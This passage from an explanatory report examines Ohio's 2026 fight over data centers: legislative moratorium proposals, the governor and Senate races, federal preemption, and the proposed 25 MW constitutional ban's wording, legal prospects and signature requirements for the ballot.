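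The leaders who control the agenda did not take up a statewide halt in their first public comments. Senate President Rob McColley, a Republican, said that "everything we've discussed before is up for discussion now," according to The Van Wert Independent's *Lame duck data center legislation?* (2026). Huffman called House Bill 646 "a good bill" that might need changes. Nickie Antonio, who leads the Senate's Democrats, said legislators should look at what local voters had told them, but she did not endorse a halt. In late November the debate was still about tax incentives and regulation.

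The moratorium would also stop data centers below 25 MW, which the constitutional amendment would not, but unlike the amendment, it would expire. Most Ohio laws take effect about 90 days after the governor signs them, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to treat them as emergencies. Without that vote, developers could weaken the moratorium by filing applications during those three months and then arguing that it came too late to apply to them.

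The Van Wert Independent reported that legislators in 16 states were considering bans on data center development as of September.

### The race for governor

Democrat Amy Acton defeated Republican Vivek Ramaswamy in the race for governor on November 3. *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad* (Skinner, 2026) reported that she led 50.7% to 46% with 81% of the votes counted. Both candidates supported some regulation. Ramaswamy opposed a moratorium and wanted more data center investment so that Ohio could compete in AI. Baram had written in August that every candidate for governor proposed a conditional moratorium, which conflicts with Skinner's later account of Ramaswamy's position.

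Acton supports a moratorium on projects that fail to meet her conditions. Developers would have to pay all their utility costs, use only union labor and follow state environmental standards. They would also have to operate more openly and sign agreements that benefit the community. She wants them to build on old industrial sites instead of farmland, Donaldson reported.

In practice, Acton's conditions are closer to requirements for building than to a halt. A 250 MW data center on an old factory site could meet them, but Conserve Ohio's amendment would forbid it. Her demand for union labor might also win over some of the unions that have defended the industry.

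Acton will take office in January. DeWine froze new tax exemptions without a new law, so Acton can probably keep the freeze in place without one. She may not be able to impose a moratorium on construction on her own, since Donaldson notes that much of what she proposed requires action by the legislature.

### The US Senate race

Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a much closer contest. Brown led 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*).

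Brown made data centers a campaign theme. According to *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026), he began running a television advertisement in July that tied Husted to the industry and to rising energy prices. A Brown advertisement said people called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." Brown also called him the "point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers. That is about the statewide total, including older facilities and ones still in planning.

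Both men had changed their positions, according to WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). A decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio. Husted had strongly backed the sales tax exemption but now said the state should stop awarding it. He said data center companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain the benefits of their projects or offer to pay local energy bills.

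Husted argued that the federal government should have little role in regulating data centers and that local governments and residents should decide. Both U.S. Senate candidates called for more oversight, but neither supported the full halt that activists wanted, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* (2026).

### Did the issue move votes?

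Many voters cared about data centers, but there is no good evidence that the issue decided either Ohio race. In national exit polls, more than half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

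Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Democrats could not stand out by opposing data centers because Republicans had turned against them too. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message.

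Reason still argues that the issue mattered, because voters' main concern about data centers is electricity prices and many named the cost of living as their top issue. This is plausible, but it would make the effect of data centers almost impossible to separate from general anger about prices. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that President Trump's falling popularity was the biggest factor in the Senate race. In the governor's race, Ramaswamy had also faced criticism from both parties over an advertisement featuring Acton's estranged mother.

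Ohio's results are also mixed. The local bans won at least 60% of the vote, far more than either Democrat received statewide, so clearly not everyone who opposed data centers voted Democratic. Brown, who campaigned hard on the issue, had a smaller share than Acton in the early counts. But he led by only 1.9 points, and if one voter in 100 switched from Husted to Brown because of data centers, the margin would have changed by two points. No published poll is precise enough to rule out a switch of that size.

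### Could Washington override the bans?

The Trump administration wants data centers built faster, but its executive orders on permits and environmental reviews do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reported that the administration has also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, or replace them with federal law. Preempting state laws on how companies may develop or use AI would not necessarily affect zoning rules on where they may build.

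Trump's December 2025 executive order also raised the possibility of limiting federal grants to states that enforce laws in conflict with his AI policy, according to Miami Herald reporter Heddles. A statewide ban in Ohio would be an easier target than a village charter because the order is directed at states.

Some experts think the federal government could try to preempt local bans directly, as it has in disputes over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines, according to a Bloomberg Law summary posted by the law firm Bracewell (2026). Scott Segal of the firm said data centers were "too important" for the country not to build. Congress passed a law that lets a federal agency approve routes for interstate gas pipelines, but it has passed no such law for data centers.

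Republicans in Congress disagree about whether to help developers or towns. A bill from Michael Baumgartner of Washington would limit federal lawsuits against construction permits for data centers, but a House committee postponed work on it in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). A bill from Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania would instead make it harder for companies to sue towns that reject their applications, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). It would also deny federal tax incentives to developers that do not sign a binding agreement to benefit the community.

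The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which Republican Representative Barrett introduced in the U.S. House in August, would offer the most direct protection for Ohio's bans. It would forbid the federal government from preempting state or local rules on where data centers may go. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on August 20, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026). It applies only to non-federal land, so even if it passed, the federal government could still offer developers sites on its own property.

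## What would the statewide ban do, and can it reach the 2027 ballot?

Conserve Ohio's amendment would ban new data centers above 25 MW everywhere in Ohio, including in townships, which cannot pass charter bans, and in cities that want the investment. To put it on the November 2027 ballot, the campaign needs about 468,160 valid signatures by June 30. In November 2026 it claimed to have about 130,000 signatures, which election officials have not yet checked. At its volunteers' pace so far, the campaign will miss that deadline but could qualify for the 2028 ballot.

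### What the amendment says

The amendment would add Section 36a to Article II of the state constitution, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Title and Summary Certified* (2026). The new section would follow an existing one on conserving natural resources.

The proposed amendment would prohibit building new infrastructure for a data center or modifying existing buildings to house one. It defines a data center as a facility that mainly or only provides digital information services and has an "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" above 25 MW, according to Dayton Daily News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*.

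The ban applies only to facilities that meet both parts of the definition. A steel mill that draws 200 MW could still be built, and so could a factory with a large computer room, because neither is mainly a digital business.

The rule on existing buildings stops a developer from avoiding the ban by filling an empty warehouse with servers. It also rules out large data centers in abandoned factories, where some critics of the industry would rather see them built than on farmland.

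The phrase "monthly demand" is probably where the misleading news reports of "25 megawatts a month" came from. Utilities often charge large customers for the highest rate at which they drew power during the billing month, and they call this figure demand. It is still a rate. The Tribune Chronicle, however, described a ban on data centers that consume over 25 megawatts "of energy per month." If the limit really were 25 megawatt-hours a month, it would cover very little:

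25,000 kWh ÷ 853 kWh per home = about 29 homes

The actual limit allows 720 times as much electricity, because a data center can draw 25 MW during every hour of a 30-day month.

The definition also refers to peak load, so it would probably cover a data center with its own gas plant. Peak load can mean all the power a building draws, whereas a utility's demand figure normally includes only power from the grid.

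### What the wording leaves open

Existing data centers could keep running, since the amendment prohibits only construction and conversion. It is less clear whether they could expand. Another building on Meta's New Albany campus would presumably count as new infrastructure. But if a 20 MW data center replaced its servers with chips that need more power, and its peak load rose to 30 MW, a court would have to decide whether the new equipment "modifies" the building.

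As with the local bans, developers could try to split a large project into several small ones. The word "aggregate" suggests that the drafters meant to count a whole site's load, but it leaves unclear whether, for example, two 20 MW buildings with separate owners, separate utility accounts and a road between them are one site. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 983*, a bill that applies to data centers above one megawatt, is more specific. It treats buildings on adjacent parcels as one data center and has a separate term for an expanded one.

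Projects already under way would cause the most expensive disputes. If voters approved the amendment on November 2, 2027, it would take effect 30 days later. Many of the 53 data center buildings under construction in late 2026 could be finished by then. The 140 planned ones would be more exposed to the ban, which gives their developers a reason to get permits and pour foundations before the vote. A serious chance of a ban could therefore speed up some projects and discourage others.

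Conserve Ohio cannot easily fix these gaps now, because a new version would need new approval from the state and new signatures. If the amendment passes, courts will probably have to answer the questions it leaves open.

### Why 25 megawatts?

Conserve Ohio told the Tribune Chronicle that 25 MW separates manageable, community-friendly facilities from industrial ones that can use as much power as a small town. In WOUB's *A group is proposing a constitutional amendment*, Danielle Kinhalt, one of the early organizers, said, "we just don't want the mega AI data centers."

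The 25 MW threshold fits that aim. Signal Akron reported that new large data centers commonly need 50 to 100 MW and that hyperscale ones now often exceed 200 to 500 MW. The number was familiar in Ohio before the petition because regulators had used it as the starting point for AEP Ohio's special tariff.

A limit on power is easier to enforce than a ban on "AI" or "hyperscale" data centers, because a utility can measure power use. But it is a crude measure of harm, since nothing about noise, water or air pollution changes suddenly at 25 MW. The ban would allow a 24 MW building with loud fans beside a neighborhood but prohibit a quiet 30 MW building on an old industrial site miles from any home.

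Because the 25 MW limit would be in the constitution, lawmakers could not change it without another statewide vote, even if it turned out to be too low or too high. That is a large part of the appeal for Conserve Ohio, which does not trust lawmakers to resist the industry.

### The case against a statewide ban

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects mainly on economic grounds, saying the amendment would put Ohio at a competitive disadvantage. Its spokesperson Dan Diorio told WYSU that data centers were moving out of central Ohio into places that wanted economic development, and that the state should "not close off everywhere" to them.

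Some Democrats and unions share the concern about jobs. State Senator Bill DeMora, a Democrat, told Signal Akron that he opposed a statewide ban because data centers bring construction work, much of it union. Bobby Angst, who manages an electrical workers' union local, said that data centers were bringing back demand for electricians and that he had pages of applicants he could send to the projects, according to the Dayton Daily News.

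The Ohio Manufacturers' Association is harder to classify because it has criticized the cost of serving data centers. In *Data Center Ban Faces Long Odds for Ballot* (2026), it wrote that data centers "are not the villain. Bad utility planning is." In the association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), its energy director, Lindsey Short, said that Ohio "should not slam the door on major technology investment" but that public frustration did not "come out of nowhere." If poor planning is the main problem, better forecasts and contracts could reduce the cost to households without a ban, but they would not address objections to noise or the loss of farms.

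Austin Baurichter, who helped write the amendment, accepts that a ban could have economic costs. In WOUB's *A proposed constitutional amendment banning large scale data centers statewide*, he said that data centers would be "worse than any alternative forms of economic development" in the long term, but that he had no "silver bullet" to offer instead.

Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the Ohio River Valley Institute, supports the first part of that argument with a comparison to natural gas. He told the Dayton Daily News that companies invested more than $110 billion in eight eastern Ohio counties with a combined population of about 300,000, yet those counties had the state's worst losses of jobs and people after the gas boom began. This is good evidence that huge investments do not guarantee local prosperity, but weaker evidence that the investment did harm, because the counties might have lost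 even more without it.

Local control may be the most difficult issue for the campaign. In the November votes, residents decided what companies could build in their own communities. A statewide ban would make that decision for New Albany, which has benefited from data centers, and for any poor town that wanted to try them. Supporters can answer that data centers also affect people outside the towns that host them, because all Ohioans share the cost of the sales tax exemption and most share the cost of PJM's capacity auctions. That is a good argument for statewide rules on taxes and electricity, but a weaker one for stopping a project that pays all its own costs in a town that wants it.

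The ban might not do much for electric bills either, because developers could still build in Pennsylvania or another state on the same regional grid.

### Would it survive in court?

State law required Attorney General Dave Yost to check only whether the petition's title and summary were fair and truthful. When he approved the summary, he wrote that this was not "an affirmation of the enforceability and constitutionality" of the amendment (Ohio Attorney General, *Petition for Initiated Constitutional Amendment*, 2026), but that does not mean he had doubts about either.

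An amendment to the state constitution is better protected than a city charter. A developer could not defeat it by showing that it conflicts with an ordinary Ohio law, and a city that wanted a data center would have trouble using its home-rule powers to get around it. Companies would probably challenge it under the US Constitution instead.

Takings and contracts claims would come from companies that had already bought land or signed agreements. The strength of those claims would vary by project, as it does under the local bans. Amazon, Meta and Google might also point to their long tax agreements with the state, but a promise not to tax a company's future buildings doesn't guarantee that it can build them.

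A developer could also argue that the ban interferes with interstate commerce, since data centers in Ohio serve customers across the country. Courts are most suspicious of state laws that favor local companies over outsiders, but the amendment treats both alike. A challenger would therefore have to show that the burden on commerce clearly outweighs the local benefits, which is difficult. An objection that the ban singles out one industry would also be unlikely to succeed, because courts usually uphold economic regulations that have any reasonable basis.

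These challenges look more likely to win money or exemptions for particular projects than to overturn the whole amendment. Congress could change that by passing a law that overrides state limits on where companies may build.

### The steps to the ballot

An initiated constitutional amendment, one that citizens propose by petition, has to pass several stages in Ohio. Conserve Ohio has completed the first three:

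1. **First signatures.** The organizers needed 1,000. About 20 volunteers collected 8,832 in eight days, WOUB reported, and the group filed them on March 16, 2026.
2. **Attorney general.** Yost certified the title and summary on March 26, the last day of his ten-day limit.
3. **Ballot Board.** This state board checks that a petition contains only one amendment, so that people can vote on each proposal separately. It approved the petition unanimously on April 2.
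4. **Main petition.** The campaign must collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. In at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties, it must also reach 5% of that county's vote.
5. **Verification.** Officials check the signatures. If there are enough, the amendment goes on the ballot, where it needs a simple majority.

The third stage could have ended the campaign. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3505.062 Ohio ballot board duties* (2025) requires the board to divide a petition that contains more than one amendment, and the organizers must submit a new title and summary for each part. WYSU reported that dividing the petition would have at least doubled the signatures they needed.

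The campaign must file its signatures by June 30, 2027, which is 125 days before the November 2 election. Officials must finish verifying them at least 65 days before the election. News reports have given both figures as deadlines.

### How record turnout raised the requirement

For 2026 the campaign needed 413,487 signatures, based on the 2022 election for governor. The November 2026 election replaced that number. Ohioans cast a record 4.7 million ballots, 59.2% of registered voters took part, and the state certified the results on December 4, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026). Not everyone who cast a ballot voted for governor, so the total for that race is slightly lower:

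10% of 4,681,598 votes for governor = about 468,160 signatures

Audits could still change the total a little, but it takes ten votes to change the requirement by one signature.

The campaign had 76,626 signatures in late June, the Tribune Chronicle reported, and claimed about 130,000 in November. That gain of about 53,400 was slightly smaller than the increase of about 54,700 in the number required. Even if every signature was valid, the campaign was 336,900 short in June and 338,200 short after the election.

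The county rule is a smaller obstacle, though progress is uneven. In June the campaign had 1,087 signatures in Trumbull County, in northeastern Ohio, 285 in neighboring Mahoning County and 59 in Columbiana County, according to the Tribune Chronicle. Its targets there were 7,388, 8,686 and 3,600, which appear to be 10% of each county's vote, about twice the legal minimum. The campaign had less than a third of that minimum in Trumbull and less than a tenth in the other two counties.

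The campaign can miss the signature minimum in 44 counties, but it still needs 468,160 valid signatures statewide. A drive that began in rural counties will have trouble reaching that total without the cities. Franklin County has more than a tenth of the state's people, so its share would be over 46,000 valid signatures. As of June, the campaign had collected about 5,000 there, including any invalid ones.

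### Can volunteers collect enough by June 30?

The campaign started slowly, sped up as the first deadline approached, and then slowed again. The VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026) reported a total of about 27,000 signatures after six weeks.

| Period in 2026 | Total at the end | Rough weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 to mid-May | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| Mid-May to late June | 76,626 | 8,000 |
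| Late June to November | 130,000 | 2,800 |

These totals may be too low because many people print the petition at home and take it to their neighbors. Baurichter said in WYSU's *Group pushing for ban on big data centers in Ohio* (2026) that there was "most likely quite a bit more out there." The slowdown after June may be because many volunteers spent the summer on petitions to ban data centers in their own towns.

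The campaign will need to collect many more than 468,160 signatures because some will be invalid. About three-quarters of the signatures in Trenton and Johnstown were valid. Before the drive began, WYSU reported that the campaign would probably have to submit close to 700,000 signatures to be sure of 413,487 valid ones, which assumes that only 59% would count. The table below shows how many more signatures the campaign needs at those two rates and one in between, starting from 130,000 on December 1, 2026.

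| Share that is valid | Total to submit | Still to collect | Per week for the 2027 ballot | Per week for the 2028 ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 624,000 | 494,000 | 16,500 | 6,000 |
| 70% | 669,000 | 539,000 | 18,000 | 6,500 |
| 59% | 793,000 | 663,000 | 22,000 | 8,000 |

To qualify for 2027, volunteers would have to collect at least twice as many signatures a week as they did in their best stretch, and about six times as many as they did after June. Much of that work would fall in winter, when there are fewer festivals and outdoor events. If they returned to 8,000 a week until the deadline, they would finish with about 370,000 signatures, too few even if all were valid.

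With 1,000 active volunteers, each would need to collect 17 to 22 signatures a week for seven months. Someone with a table outside a busy library could collect that many in an afternoon, but getting 1,000 people to do it every week would be difficult. After June, volunteers averaged about three signatures a week each.

### How other petition drives have done

Successful campaigns for constitutional amendments in Ohio usually pay people to collect signatures. WYSU reported that recent drives submitted more than 700,000 signatures. DeMora told Signal Akron that even the Ohio Democratic Party could not have qualified an amendment by July without spending a few million dollars on professionals. Conserve Ohio had raised only thousands of dollars by July.

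Volunteer drives have a poor record. In 2016, supporters of a clean energy amendment needed 305,591 signatures and had only about 40,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Clean Energy Initiative (2016)*. A volunteer campaign to abolish property taxes also missed the 2026 deadline, even though its cause was popular and it started several months before Conserve Ohio. It now hopes to make the 2027 ballot too, according to WYSU's *Ohio property tax opponents -- who failed to make this fall's ballot* (2026).

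Conserve Ohio has done much better than the clean energy campaign, collecting about 28% of the signatures it needs under its new requirement. It also has the publicity from November's local victories. But its best chance of reaching the 2027 ballot is probably a wealthy ally to pay for signature gatherers. Baurichter said in April that the organizers would look into any institutional support they could get. Accepting it would reduce their appeal as an all-volunteer campaign somewhat and give opponents a better reason to ask who was paying.

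### Do the old signatures still count?

Signatures that the campaign collected before missing the 2026 deadline almost certainly still count toward the 2027 ballot. Ohio lets petitions circulate indefinitely, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* (2026). Some signatures will become invalid anyway, because people who signed in April 2026 may have moved or died by the time officials check the petition.

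The same rule means missing the 2027 deadline would not end the campaign either. The requirement will stay at about 468,160 signatures until the next election for governor, in 2030. To get on the November 2028 ballot, the campaign would have until early July of that year and would need to collect 6,000 to 8,000 signatures a week. Its volunteers collected about 6,400 a week between April and late June 2026, which is within that range, but keeping up that pace for a year and a half would be hard.

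Each year of delay hurts supporters of the ban, because developers can finish more data centers and the amendment would not close them.

### Would voters approve it?

Polls suggest that the amendment would start with a lead if it reached the ballot, although the best-known results are about different questions. Gallup found that about 70% of Americans opposed building a data center in their area. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% supported a temporary ban on construction. That figure probably comes from the university's YouGov survey of 1,000 likely voters, conducted from September 29 to October 9, 2026, which had a margin of error of four percentage points.

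Someone in Gallup's majority might dislike the noise and traffic of a nearby data center but have no objection to one in an industrial park two counties away. Someone who told Bowling Green's pollsters that they wanted a pause might expect construction to resume under better rules. The amendment has no end date and no exception for good projects or willing towns, so it goes further than either group necessarily supports.

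The local votes are closer to the statewide question, because most were on permanent bans with the same threshold. But those voters were deciding about their own communities, many of which already had organized opposition. A statewide vote would include people who live far from any proposed site.

Opponents would also spend more. The companies with the most to lose are among the richest in the world, and unions could campaign beside them on jobs. Support for ballot measures often falls when voters hear a well-funded case against them. In the Bowling Green survey, 71 percent wanted a pause. The amendment could lose 20 points from that level and still pass, but this assumes everyone who wants a pause would initially support a permanent limit.

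The electorate will also be different in 2027. Ohio will have no race for governor or president that year, so turnout will probably be lower than in 2026. Polls of all adults, such as the Ohio Northern University and SurveyUSA poll of 1,650 Ohioans, are therefore a weaker guide than polls of likely voters. Low turnout could help Conserve Ohio if its supporters are the most determined voters, as they seem to have been in Piqua. A 2028 vote would coincide with a presidential election, which would bring in millions more voters who have never been to a meeting about a data center.
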